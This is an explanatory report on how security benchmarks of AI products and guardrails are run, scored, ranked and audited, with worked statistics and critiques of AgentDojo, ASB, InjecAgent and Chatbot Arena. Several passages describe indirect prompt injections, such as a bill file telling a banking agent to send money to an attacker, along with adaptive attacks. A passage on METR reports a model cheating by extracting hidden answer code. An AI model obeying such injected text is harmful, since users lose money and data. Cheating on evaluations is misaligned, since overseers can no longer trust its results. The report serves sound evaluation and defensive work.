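# Publishing security benchmarks of commercial AI products: registering the method, validating the tests and limiting comparative claims

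## Security tests of AI products and the claims made from them

A security benchmark of an AI product is a test suite made up of attacks, harmless requests and rules for scoring what the product does with them. Software vendors, test laboratories, university groups and government institutes publish the scores, often as tables of named products. Companies that lack the staff to run such tests rely on these tables when they buy AI products.

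Most of the attacks discussed here are prompt injections, in which someone places text in an AI model's input to make it act against its user's or operator's instructions. They work because a language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text and has no formal way to tell them apart. An attacker types a direct injection into the chat, but hides an indirect injection in an email, web page or document that the model reads while working for someone else. Indirect injection became a serious commercial risk once companies turned models into agents, which can use tools to search a mailbox, edit code or pay a bill.

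### Models, guardrails and agent-security products

Some tests measure only a model's own resistance to attack, including any resistance its maker trained into it. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models and succeeded 8,648 times. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

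A guardrail is a filter outside the model that inspects inputs, outputs or tool calls and can block them. Testers often feed it texts and record which ones it flags, without connecting it to a model. *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (2026) describes a test of this type, in which researchers inserted hostile instructions into legal contracts and ran eleven guardrails on them. Such a test shows whether the filter recognises an attack, but not whether a model would have obeyed the text that got through.

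An agent-security product protects an AI agent while it works. It may monitor the documents the agent retrieves, the tools it registers, the calls it makes and what it writes to memory. The test laboratory NSS Labs groups products in this market as "AI Protection Systems" and includes their control of tool use among the eight dimensions of its method. *StepGuard* (2026) describes the usual set-up for a research guard. The researchers placed the guard just before the agent executes a tool call, then measured how often attacks succeeded and how often the agent still finished the user's work. A product in that position can miss the hostile text entirely and still protect the user by blocking the harmful tool call, such as a payment.

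A tester who doesn't distinguish between these objects will credit the wrong party. An agent built on a resistant model will ignore many injections on its own, so a guardrail sold alongside it will look effective whether or not it blocks any.

### One test from start to score

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a free test environment that many later evaluations reuse. It contains a simulated office workspace, a Slack account, a travel agency and a bank, each with its own tools and dummy data. For each of the four, the researchers wrote a list of ordinary user tasks and a list of attacker goals, then paired every task with every goal. The bank has 16 tasks and 9 goals, which makes 144 attack cases, and the four together have 629.

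In one of the banking cases, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a text file. The tester has added an instruction to the file telling the agent to send as much money as possible to the attacker's account. The wording that worked best in 2024 addressed both the model and the user by name and said the model had to do this task before the user's.

The agent calls its file-reading tool, which returns the file's contents, including the injected passage. The security product then flags or passes this output. One of the defences that Debenedetti and colleagues tried was a small classifier that read every tool output and halted the agent as soon as it flagged anything. If the classifier passes the file, the text reaches the model, which may pay the bill and ignore the injected passage, or may call the transfer tool and empty the account.

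When the run ends, a short program compares the state of the bank before and after to check whether money went to the attacker. Another check determines whether the agent paid the bill. The designers preferred a program to a second language model as judge because an injection strong enough to hijack the agent might hijack the judge as well. The choice of judge affects scores even when the injection doesn't hijack the judge. For *INFUSE* (2026), another suite of indirect injections, a language-model judge counted 19.6% of attack runs as successful and a rule-based check counted 15.4%.

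Whether money moved is too coarse a measure for scoring a product. The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), an industry body founded in 2008, includes security vendors and the laboratories that test them. The June draft of its *Guidelines for Testing of Agentic Security Products* (2026) has six outcomes: the product prevented the harm; the product raised an alert but the harm went ahead; the model refused on its own; the model's output described something as suspicious but the harm went ahead; neither the product nor the model detected anything; or the tester cannot determine what happened. AMTSO's *Documents* page lists a version of the guidelines adopted on 2 September.

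To sort a case into one of these categories, the tester also needs a baseline run of the same case with the product absent or disabled. Some attacks cause no harm even then. These cases are inert, and their failure when the product is running is not evidence that the product stopped them.

In an invented example of scoring, a laboratory has 200 banking attacks and 100 harmless tasks. In the baseline run, the attacker gets the money in 160 cases. Those attacks count as valid, and the other 40 as inert. With the product switched on, the product stops 120 of the valid attacks. The model itself refuses another 12, because its behaviour varies from run to run, and the remaining 28 succeed. The product also stops 5 of the harmless tasks.

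- Block rate, the share of valid attack cases that the product stops: 120 of 160, or 75%.
- Attack success rate, the share of attack cases that reach their harmful outcome: 28 of 160, or 17.5%.
- False positive rate, the share of harmless cases that the product wrongly flags or blocks: 5 of 100, or 5%.

The block rate and the attack success rate do not add up to 100%, because the 12 refusals are credited to the model. A tester who is careless or has a stake in the result might count every case in which no money moved as a block, including the inert cases. The count would then be 172 of 200, and the tester could claim that the same product "blocked 86% of attacks".

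A benchmark has to report the false positive rate alongside the block rate because a filter that blocks everything scores 100% on attacks. In the contract test, some guardrails flagged nearly every document and others almost none, and no guardrail was better in every respect than a crude pattern-matching rule. One small guard had no false positives, but when the researchers paired each poisoned contract with its clean original, that guard picked out the poisoned copy less often than random guessing would.

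*HE-Guardrail* (2026) reports milder versions of the trade-off. Llama Guard, a widely used guardrail from Meta, rejected 33 of 1,805 harmless prompts (1.83%), while two research detectors rejected one and three. The paper attributes the lower figures to more permissive detection rules, not better guardrails, and notes that Llama Guard was also the best of the three at rejecting attacks. In an agent, a false positive interrupts legitimate work. The AgentDojo classifier halted so many harmless runs that the agent completed a markedly smaller share of ordinary tasks.

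### What each claim needs

"Product A blocked 86% of these cases" describes the result of a completed test. To support it, a vendor needs the counts, the cases or a fair description of them, the product's version and settings, a baseline run and a definition of "blocked". A vendor that has done the work can supply these. The claim also has to specify the test conditions, including the number of attempts. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes a test of five attacker goals against an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. On average, the attacks succeeded 57% of the time with one attempt each and 80% with 25 attempts.

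A comparative claim, such as "Product A blocked more than product B", needs everything above for both products, on the same cases and under the same conditions. It also needs both false positive rates and a difference larger than chance would produce. The tester must have set up the other product as competently as the one they favour.

Each guardrail requires input in a particular format and words its verdicts differently, so the tester writes a small adapter for each. Few vendors acknowledge that a competitor's unexpectedly low score may reflect the adapter or the benchmark as well as the competitor's model. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), a paper from the makers of one guardrail, does acknowledge this, and for that reason draws its conclusions about model size mainly from comparisons within one developer's product family.

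Conditions can also differ in tests of models. Dziemian and colleagues switched off extended reasoning to compare the models on equal terms, but not in three of them, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came last. Participants also chose their own targets, and a few skilled ones accounted for a disproportionate share of the successes. A gap between 0.5% and 8.5% may well hold up despite these differences, but a gap of half a point between neighbours in the table is less likely to.

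Small gaps between scores are common in older branches of security testing. In 2026 the security vendor Elastic announced that it had achieved the highest score, "alongside two other vendors", in a test of protection against ordinary malware, blocking 399 of 400 threats. Each threat counted for a quarter of a percentage point, and one different result would have changed which vendors shared first place.

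A claim that a product is "the most secure" goes beyond any particular test run because it covers every rival, whether or not the tester included it, and every attack a customer might meet, including those not yet written. A test could support such a claim only if its cases represented those attacks fairly and attackers had adapted their methods to each product. CAISI's work gives an idea of how much adaptation matters. The strongest attack in the standard AgentDojo set succeeded against the Claude agent 11% of the time. CAISI staff and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) then wrote attacks specifically for that model and tried them on tasks they had held back, where the strongest succeeded 81% of the time.

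Calling a product "most secure" also requires deciding which harms count for more. CAISI's average of 57% gave equal weight to an innocuous email sent to a stranger and an attack that stole the user's five largest files, deleted the originals and left a ransom note. A product that stopped only the email would score the same on that measure as one that stopped only the extortion. Good tests also don't necessarily aim to measure real-world risk. Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn, because their attackers could read the entire earlier conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. None of the tests described here comes close to supporting an unqualified claim of "most secure".

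### Who publishes, and what they gain

Vendors test their own products and those of their rivals. Luis Corrons of the security company Gen says in an AMTSO leaflet hosted by SE Labs that outside tests help the company improve its products and "show our strong results to users". A vendor may also publish a test of something it does not sell. Harme (2025) reports in *New benchmark tool aims to strengthen AI agent security* that the security companies Check Point and Lakera released a benchmark of the models inside agents, developed with input from UK AISI researchers. Such a test may be sound, but evidence that models break easily also helps sell protection around them.

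Laboratories that charge vendors for testing serve both the buyers who read the scores and the vendors who pay for them. A vendor that does badly may not come back. In its entry in AMTSO's list of tester members, one laboratory promises that its services help vendors "gain market advantage". Vendors can also be involved in a laboratory's method without buying a test. *NSS Labs backs AI guardrail tests amid security fears* (Knowles, 2026) describes a white paper on guardrail testing that NSS Labs published with support from F5, AWS and Microsoft; AWS and Microsoft both sell guardrails. Involving these vendors makes sense because their engineers know the technology, but it also gives them a say in what the test will reward.

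A laboratory that funds its own tests depends less on vendors, but it needs attention to stay in business, and a surprising winner attracts more attention than a set of near-ties. Academics seek publications and citations, so they have reason to build test suites that existing products fail. When a paper introduces a new defence, its authors have much the same stake in the comparison as a vendor would.

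Public bodies gain data and expertise from taking part in security tests. CAISI explains in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that it contributed to the competition's analysis and will receive data on the attackers' strategies. It also argues that comparative benchmarks help users judge the risks of the models they might adopt. This is the best argument for ranking products, because buyers have to choose, and without published comparisons they will choose on reputation or price. Public bodies also have interests of their own. CAISI, a US agency, has reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek are more vulnerable to hijacking than leading American ones, and it should expect readers abroad to check that finding.

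Many projects mix these roles. The company Gray Swan ran the competition, UK AISI and several AI developers sponsored it, and employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are among the paper's co-authors. The most resistant model came from a company with co-authors on the paper, and the least resistant came from a company without any. Nothing in the paper suggests favouritism, which would have been hard to arrange because the organisers hid the models' names from participants and used programmatic checks in most scenarios. Readers can judge the risk of favouritism only because the method is public.

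Test laboratories and vendors had this problem long before AI products. When AMTSO formed, Righard Zwienenberg of the vendor Norman complained in BetaNews' *Security companies forge an anti-malware standards organization* (2008) that "most tests have a different winner" and that testers mostly left their methods undescribed. Three norms would reduce the problem. First, testers should publish their method before their results, as SecureIQLab did when it posted its plan for an AI security test on 23 March 2026, twelve days before the start date given in AMTSO's *SecureIQLab AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026). Second, before releasing any score, testers should show that the suite measures what they say it measures, by demonstrating that its attacks work and its harmless tasks can be completed. Third, neither testers nor vendors should make ranking claims that the evidence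 cannot support.

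## How chance and choice can produce a false ranking

A table of scores can rank products in the wrong order even when every attack works, every harmless task is feasible and nobody cheats. One reason is chance, since a suite contains only a few hundred of the possible attacks, and a different few hundred would have produced different scores. Testers also make choices about settings, exclusions and publication, often after seeing the scores, and those choices can move a product several places in the ranking.

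### Two guardrails and 200 attacks

Suppose guardrail A blocks 172 of 200 valid attacks (86%) and guardrail B blocks 164 (82%), so A leads by 4 points. The standard error measures how much a score typically varies with the particular cases sampled. For a block rate *p* on *n* cases, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which gives 2.45 points for A and 2.72 for B. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares, or 3.66 points.

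A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the observed difference, so here it runs from about −3 to +11 points. If a tester repeated the test many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true difference. This interval includes zero, so the results are consistent with anything from B being better by 3 points to A being better by 11. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) calls the order of such a pair "statistically unresolved".

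That calculation treats the two scores as if they came from separate sets of attacks. In fact both guardrails faced the same 200, and some attacks are hard for any product to catch. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, therefore recommends working out the difference case by case. An attack counts +1 if only A blocks it, −1 if only B does, and 0 if the two products agree. The standard error then comes from the spread of those values, and the more often the products agree, the smaller it is. The two totals, 172 and 164, don't reveal how often that happens. They fit all of these patterns:

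| Blocked only by A | Blocked only by B | A's lead (points) | 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | 23 | 4 | −3.2 to +11.2 |
| 14 | 6 | 4 | −0.4 to +8.4 |
| 10 | 2 | 4 | +0.6 to +7.4 |

The first row is roughly what one would expect if the two products' successes were independent, and it gives the same interval as before. In the last row the interval excludes zero, and A's lead is hard to attribute to chance. A cruder check gives a similar result. If the products were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss. Twelve tosses split 10–2 or more unevenly only about 4% of the time, while twenty split 14–6 or more unevenly about 12% of the time. Someone who sees only "86%" and "82%" on a scorecard cannot tell which row applies.

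The same reasoning shows how many cases a test needs. Miller's formula, in its simplest form, is *n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *v*/*d*², where *d* is the gap the tester wants to detect and *v* is the variance of the case-by-case differences. The two constants set a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of that size. With inputs that Miller describes as fictional but reasonable, detecting a gap of 3 points takes 969 questions. If A and B disagree on 10% of attacks, as in the middle row, detecting a true lead of 4 points takes about 480 cases. With 200 cases, the test can reliably detect only leads of about 6 points or more.

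Running each case several times helps when an agent's behaviour varies from run to run. In another of Miller's examples, taking ten answers instead of one to each of 198 questions lets a tester detect a gap of 7.5 points instead of 13.2. The benefit is limited because repeating an attack doesn't add a new attack to the sample. Miller also warns testers against lowering the model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, just to make scores steadier. Doing so changes the behaviour they set out to measure.

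All of these intervals rest on the assumption that the 200 attacks are a random sample of a larger population. Security testers rarely sample at random. They write attacks themselves or collect ones that have worked before, and nobody has a list of all possible attacks to sample from. The interval is therefore better read as the minimum uncertainty. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes descriptive statements about the attacks tried, inferential claims about a wider population of attacks, and evaluative claims that one system is safer. The inferential claim "A blocks more attacks" needs an interval, whereas the descriptive statement "A blocked more of these 200" may not. Even a narrow interval doesn't support the inferential claim if the test suite measures the wrong thing.

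### Ten products with no real differences

The problem grows with the number of products compared. Suppose ten products have the same true block rate of 80%, each is tested on 200 cases, and their errors are independent. Each score then has a standard error of 2.8 points. On average, the best of the ten scores will be about 84% and the worst about 76%, a spread of nearly 9 points between equally good products. When all ten face the same cases, their errors are usually correlated, which narrows the spread. With a correlation of 0.5, it would be about 6 points, which is still enough to make one product look clearly better than another.

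Ten products also make 45 pairs, so a tester who checks every pair at the usual 5% level should expect about two "significant" differences even if the products don't differ. The standard remedy is to require stronger evidence when making more comparisons. Statisticians often use Holm's correction, which starts from each comparison's p-value, the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the products were equal. With nine comparisons, the smallest p-value must fall below one-ninth of the usual threshold, the next below one-eighth, and so on until a p-value misses its threshold.

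*Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) uses such corrected tests to give each model a range of possible ranks. A product's best possible rank is one plus the number of rivals that did significantly better. Its worst possible rank is the total number of products minus the number that did significantly worse. If the tests find no significant differences among ten products, each gets the range 1 to 10.

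*TraceDance* (2026), a system for building agent benchmarks from records of real use, compared nine models. Claude Opus 4.8 came first with a pass rate of 33.5%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro was second with 29.3%. Both models faced the same 107 benchmarks, and the interval for the difference between them runs from 1.7 to 6.6 points, so first place is secure even though the intervals around the two scores overlap heavily (28.7 to 38.2 and 24.8 to 34.0). The next four models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, have pass rates between 27.2% and 29.3% and could rank anywhere from second to fifth. The last four could rank anywhere from sixth to ninth. Neighbours within each group don't differ significantly, so the evidence supports only three groups, rather than a full ranking from first to ninth.

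*TraceDance* gets its rank ranges by bootstrapping. It draws 107 benchmarks at random from its own 107, with repeats allowed, re-ranks the models, and does this 5,000 times. This common method is less reliable where rankings are most doubtful. In simulations reported in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026), bootstrap ranges contained the true ranks only 66% of the time when some models were exactly tied, compared with 98% for ranges built from pairwise tests. The ranges for the middle and bottom groups in *TraceDance* may therefore be too narrow. The evidence for the gaps between the groups is stronger because it comes from intervals for the differences themselves.

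Very large tests have the opposite problem. With 100,000 independent cases per product, a gap of half a percentage point between block rates near 80% would be statistically significant, though few buyers would notice it. Neuhof and Benjamini suggest using an indifference margin. The tester decides in advance that a gap below, say, 2 points doesn't matter in practice, and then tests whether the real gap exceeds that margin.

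### Cases that resemble one another

Security suites often produce many test cases by combining a short list of components, as AgentDojo does with its user tasks and attacker goals. Others reword one attack many times. A guardrail that recognises the attack will probably stop most of the versions, and one that doesn't will miss most of them, so the tester learns much less from the tenth version than from the first.

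Suppose a suite of 200 attacks consists of 20 ideas with ten wordings each, and results within an idea have a correlation of 0.5. The variance of the score is then 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.5 = 5.5 times what it would be if the attacks were independent. The 200 attacks give only as much information as about 36 independent ones, and the margin of error around a block rate of 80% widens from ±5.5 points to ±13. If every wording of an idea gave the same result, the suite would give only as much information as 20 independent attacks.

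The effect on real data can be as large. Miller calculated standard errors for Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. Treating the questions as independent gave a standard error of 0.44, while grouping them by passage gave 1.34, about three times as much. On RACE-H, a reading test with only a few questions per passage, grouping increased the standard error by just 10%. Correction can also change which model seems to be ahead. In Miller's invented comparison of two models on three tests, one model leads on two of the tests. Once the answers are paired and related questions are grouped, the only significant difference is on the third test, where that model is behind.

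How to group the cases depends on the claim. Neuhof and Benjamini ranked 15 language models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, using 57 subjects, 100 questions per subject and 100 versions of the prompt. When they counted every answer as a separate observation, nearly all uncertainty disappeared and the models fell into a clear order. When they treated the subjects as the sample, the ranges overlapped, and any of three models could have been fourth. Both analyses used the same scores, but the first applies to those particular questions, while the second is meant to estimate how the models would rank on subjects the test left out. A company buying a guardrail nearly always needs the second kind of analysis, since attackers won't limit themselves to the attacks in the suite.

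A buyer will use the product in an environment that the tester never tried. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* shows how to predict a range for a model's rank on a new task from its ranks on earlier ones, provided that the new task comes from the same distribution. For the range to contain the model's rank at least 90% of the time, with the permitted error split evenly between the method's two stages, the formula requires 39 tasks. Two or three test suites are therefore too few to predict much about how products would rank in a buyer's own environment.

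### When attacks are rare

A test suite may be half attacks, but real traffic is mostly harmless, so a guardrail's alerts are less often correct in real use than in the test. Suppose guardrail X detects 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 2% of harmless requests, and 1 request in 100 is an attack. Out of 10,000 requests, 100 are attacks, and X detects 90 of them. It also wrongly flags 2% of the other 9,900, or 198 requests. Only 90 of its 288 alerts, or 31%, are correct. On a suite with equal numbers of attacks and harmless requests, 98% of its alerts would be correct.

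The mix of attacks and harmless requests can also reverse a ranking. Guardrail Y detects only 80% of attacks but flags just 0.5% of harmless requests. On the balanced suite, X sorts 94% of cases correctly and Y about 90%. In the traffic described above, Y sorts 99.3% correctly and X 97.9%, and 62% of Y's alerts are for real attacks. Y lets through ten more attacks per 10,000 requests but raises about 150 fewer false alarms. The better choice depends on how much harm a successful attack does compared with interrupting someone's work, which neither ranking measures.

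Small errors in the false positive rate can greatly change the share of alerts that are correct, and testers often measure that rate on few cases. If X wrongly flagged 2 of 100 harmless cases, the 95% interval for its true rate runs from about 0.2% to 7%. In the same traffic, 79% of its alerts would be correct at the lower end of that interval and 11% at the upper end. A tester who has 1,000 attacks and only 100 harmless requests can therefore estimate the block rate quite precisely but can hardly tell whether the product is usable.

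### Publishing only the best result

A vendor that chooses which results to publish can make chance differences look like a real advantage. Suppose a vendor tests its product and four equally good competitors on ten suites. Its product has a one-in-five chance of coming first on each suite. If the suites give independent results, the probability that it never comes first is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so it has an 89% chance of at least one win. The vendor can then publish a suite it won, report every figure in it truthfully and leave out the other nine. Suites that share attacks would lower the chance of a win, but even three independent suites would give the product a 49% chance.

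A vendor can get the same effect from one suite by entering several builds of its product. If it enters ten equally good builds with a true rate of 80%, the top score will average about 84%, as with the ten equal products above. In a retest on fresh attacks, the top-scoring build would average 80%.

The best-documented case of this comes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard for language models in general, not for security. Users see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and a statistical model turns the votes into ratings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data from about 2 million of these contests. For January to March 2025, it counted 27 private variants from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Providers did not have to publish the scores of variants they dropped. Many of the paper's authors work for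 Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

To test how much repeated entry helps, Singh and colleagues submitted the same Cohere model twice without telling the organisers. The two copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. They then entered two different versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

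Arena, the company behind the leaderboard, disputed much of this. It said that all providers could test private variants, that its policy had been public since March 2024, and that the confidence intervals of the two identical copies overlapped. It also rejected the paper's simulation of the gain, because the researchers had chosen the spread of scores arbitrarily. The paper gives inconsistent figures for the gain, with about 100 points for 10 variants in its summary and about 50 points for 20 in its text. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrived.

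Arena has the better argument about the size of the effect, since the simulation provides little evidence about the real leaderboard. Its defence based on overlapping intervals is weaker because, although the overlap confirms that the two copies did not really differ, one still ranked several places higher, and a provider free to choose would have published that one. Arena is also right that picking the best of several different variants can produce a better model, which is a legitimate use of a test. The problem is using the same votes both to choose the winner and to report its score.

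New votes solve that problem, and the operator's remedy relies on them. Its September 2025 policy, published under the name LMArena, still allows several private variants but marks a model's score as preliminary until enough users have voted on the model after its release. Singh and colleagues had asked for stricter rules that would make every score permanently public and cap the number of private variants. A static security suite receives no new votes, so an inflated score stays inflated until somebody writes new attacks.

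### Decisions made after seeing the scores

A tester can also change a ranking without running anything twice. Many guardrails give each text a score and block it above a threshold. Suppose guardrail C blocks 160 of the 200 attacks (80%) at its default threshold and wrongly flags 2 of 100 harmless requests. At a lower threshold, it blocks 176 attacks (88%) and wrongly flags 8 harmless requests. If a table lists only block rates, the lower threshold moves C from behind B to ahead of A. Reporting both rates would show that C also flags more harmless requests, but not how its threshold was chosen. If C's vendor tried a dozen thresholds on the test cases and kept the one with the best combination of rates, it tuned C to those cases, while A and B ran on their defaults.

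Excluding test cases can also produce a false ranking. In the middle row of the earlier table, A alone blocked 14 attacks and B alone blocked 6. Suppose that B's vendor reviews the attacks its product missed and finds reasons to drop 12 of those that A caught, such as a server timeout, an unrealistic request or a case outside the product's intended use. B now has 164 blocks out of 188 (87%) and A has 160 (85%), so removing 6% of the cases has put B in the lead. Each reason might be sound, but nobody looked for similar reasons to drop the attacks that only B had blocked. Some exclusions are necessary, such as removing inert cases, and they are safe when the tester applies the same rule to every product without looking at which one gains.

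The product's configuration and harness can have even larger effects. The harness is the software that connects a model to its tools and manages its memory. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that tests how well AI systems explore, work out the rules and plan. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs it, reported results for one OpenAI model with two harnesses in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which gives every provider's models the same minimal interface, and 99.9% with a Provider Adapter, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations. Across six settings for reasoning effort, scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% with the Standard harness and from 96.7% to 99.9% with the Provider Adapter.

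Both numbers are real results, but they measure different things. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different providers, and the Provider Adapter to see what a model can do with the features its own provider designed for it. There is a fair case for using the Provider Adapter, because any developer can switch on those features, and a customer who uses them will learn little from a test without them. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

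The false comparison came from mixing results from two harnesses. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including The Next Web in its own launch coverage, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's figure came from the Standard harness. On the same harness, Astra still led by 62.7% to 7.8%. Security products are seldom 55 points apart. If a vendor connects its own guardrail so that it sees every tool call, but connects a rival's so that it sees only the user's messages, the difference in set-up could easily be larger than the difference in quality.

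Scoring rules matter most when a product does something the tester did not plan for. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the "time horizon" of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Under METR's standard rule, which counts cheating as failure, the estimate was 11.3 hours, with an interval of 5 to 40. Counting the same attempts as successes raised it above 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400, because several of the longest tasks then had no data. METR published all three figures and said it considered none of them a robust measurement.

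Readers could not have seen this from an ordinary confidence interval. The interval around 11.3 hours describes the uncertainty under one scoring rule, and the estimate under another rule lies far outside it. METR's standard rule at least existed before the results. If METR had chosen the rule afterwards, it could have presented the model as unremarkable or as far ahead of everything else.

Security testers have similar freedom in deciding what counts as a successful attack. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a study that reported a success rate of 89% for its own attack method and 31% for an established one. The new method could draw on 392 responses for each harmful request, and the established one on a single response. An attack with a 1% chance of working on each try has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries, so the two percentages measured different things. A product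 comparison goes wrong in the same way if one product faces a single attempt per case and another faces 25, or if the tester counts the model's own refusals as successes for one guardrail but not for another. Automatic judges can add further bias if they misclassify one product's output more often than another's.

This can happen without bad faith. Two thresholds, two harnesses, two exclusion rules and two scoring rules make sixteen possible versions of one test, and a tester who runs only one of them may still have picked it because an early look at the data made it seem sensible. Outsiders can rarely tell how the version was chosen. According to The Next Web, *Fortune* compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post for Astra and found that five figures had changed after publication. One was GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ExploitBench, which rose from 5.5% to 11.5% because the new figure reflected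 a reasoning setting that OpenAI doesn't sell. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, used the word "benchmaxxing" for re-running tests under different conditions until the number improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI gave a milder explanation, that configurations and grading are often still changing in the last hours before a launch. Not every change to the post favoured Astra.

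A score chosen because it was high will tend to be too high, whether the person choosing it wanted a sale or sincerely thought the last configuration was the right one. Testers can prevent much of this by fixing their rules before they see results. For decisions they did not foresee, they can report the score under each defensible rule, as METR did. If the order of two products changes from one rule to another, the test has not established which ranks higher.

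## What audits of security test suites have found

If a test suite's attacks don't work or its scoring rules count the wrong events, careful statistical analysis can't correct the results. Since 2025, several groups have audited public suites by rerunning the cases, checking the labels and comparing the results with those from other suites. Many of the faults they found are large enough to change which product or model ranks higher.

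The audits concern construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) divides this into several parts. A test has content validity if its tasks represent every important aspect of the property, so a suite on indirect injection that used only emails would lack it. A test has convergent validity if its results agree with those of tests for similar properties. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives the example of mathematical reasoning tests, whose scores should converge to some degree. Similarly, two suites meant to measure prompt injection detection should rank guardrails in roughly the same order.

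### Four agent suites and one filter

Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, tested a simple defence on four public suites. Their filter, the Sanitizer, is a language model placed between the agent and its tools. It receives the user's task and each tool output, and rewrites the output without any suspicious instructions. They did not tune its prompt for any suite. With GPT-4o as the agent, the Sanitizer cut the attack success rate from 57.7% to zero on AgentDojo and from 56.1% to zero on τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks to which the researchers had added data-stealing attacks.

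Bhagwatkar and colleagues overstate their results when they claim "perfect security" on all four suites, because 16.3% of attacks on Agent Security Bench (ASB) still succeeded. The filter also reduced the share of AgentDojo tasks that the agent completed without attacks from 83% to 74%. Even so, once an untuned filter cuts successful attacks to zero on a suite, no other product can score better on attacks. That result could mean that the filter is excellent or that the attacks are weak, and Bhagwatkar and colleagues mostly blame the suites.

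In several AgentDojo tasks, the injected text replaces information the agent needs. One injection overwrites the items and amounts in a bill that the user wants paid, so the agent fails the task even if it ignores the attack. Some checks are also too strict. In one Slack task, the agent must send a summary to a particular person, and the scoring program requires exactly one new message in that person's inbox, so an agent that sends the right summary plus one other message fails. After researchers repaired such cases, an unprotected GPT-4o agent completed 72% of its tasks under attack instead of 61%. These faults distort the task completion rate more than they distort the attack success rate, so they matter most when a tester compares how much products interfere with useful work.

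ASB has a more serious fault. It adds the attacker's tool to the agent's selection even if the agent did not choose it, then counts the attack as successful if the agent calls that tool. When the researchers let the agent choose from all the tools, including the attacker's, the success rate against unprotected GPT-4o fell from 73.6% to 9.3%. An agent with no protection therefore looked safer on the repaired suite than the filtered agent had on the original. ASB also measures useful work poorly, because its tools return fixed replies and the scoring program checks only whether the agent called the expected tools. Some models called every available tool at every step and earned perfect scores.

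InjecAgent, the last of the three suites they criticise, does not measure useful work, so a filter that deleted every tool output would look ideal. Its attacks are also dated. Unprotected GPT-4o obeyed only 8.3% of the basic ones and 3.8% of the "enhanced" ones.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues advise researchers to stop using ASB and InjecAgent for security evaluations and to use their corrected version of AgentDojo, with their own filter as a baseline. They have an obvious interest in that advice, but their case against ASB doesn't depend on the filter, because the drop from 73.6% to 9.3% occurred with no defence in place.

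### Errors in labels and scoring

EVMBench tests whether AI agents can find, fix and exploit flaws in smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm released it in February 2026 with 120 vulnerabilities from 40 security audits. OpenZeppelin (2026) reviewed part of it two weeks later and concluded that four vulnerabilities rated "high" could not be exploited. In one, an attacker supposedly drains a payment channel by pushing a subtraction below zero, which makes the result wrap round to a huge number. Since version 0.8, the contract's programming language has checked for this and cancelled the transaction.

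An agent loses points for correctly ignoring such a flaw and gains them for reporting it. If all 120 vulnerabilities counted equally, four would be worth 3.3 points, which is enough to change the order of agents with close scores. OpenZeppelin says the errors could reorder the leaderboard, but it published no rescored results. All four came from contracts for one project, Tempo, so they are weak evidence of the error rate in the rest of the suite. OpenZeppelin recommends that expert auditors review such suites before release, and it has a commercial interest because it sells security audits and is developing AI security tools. That interest is less of a worry because anyone who can read the contracts can check the four findings.

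Wrong labels can also make attacks look weaker than they are. *Just Ask Jev* (2026), a paper by the developers of the Jev detector, re-examined 300 cases from an older suite, Open-Prompt-Injection. The official labels counted 211 responses as attack successes. Checking whether each response had answered the attacker's task gave 293, which raises the attack success rate from 70% to 98%. The correction also helped Jev, which had disagreed with the official labels in 89 cases. The paper attributed 83 of those disagreements to wrong labels and none to errors by Jev. The check is simple enough for others to apply, but a vendor that rechecks only the cases its product was marked wrong on will tend to find label errors that favour it.

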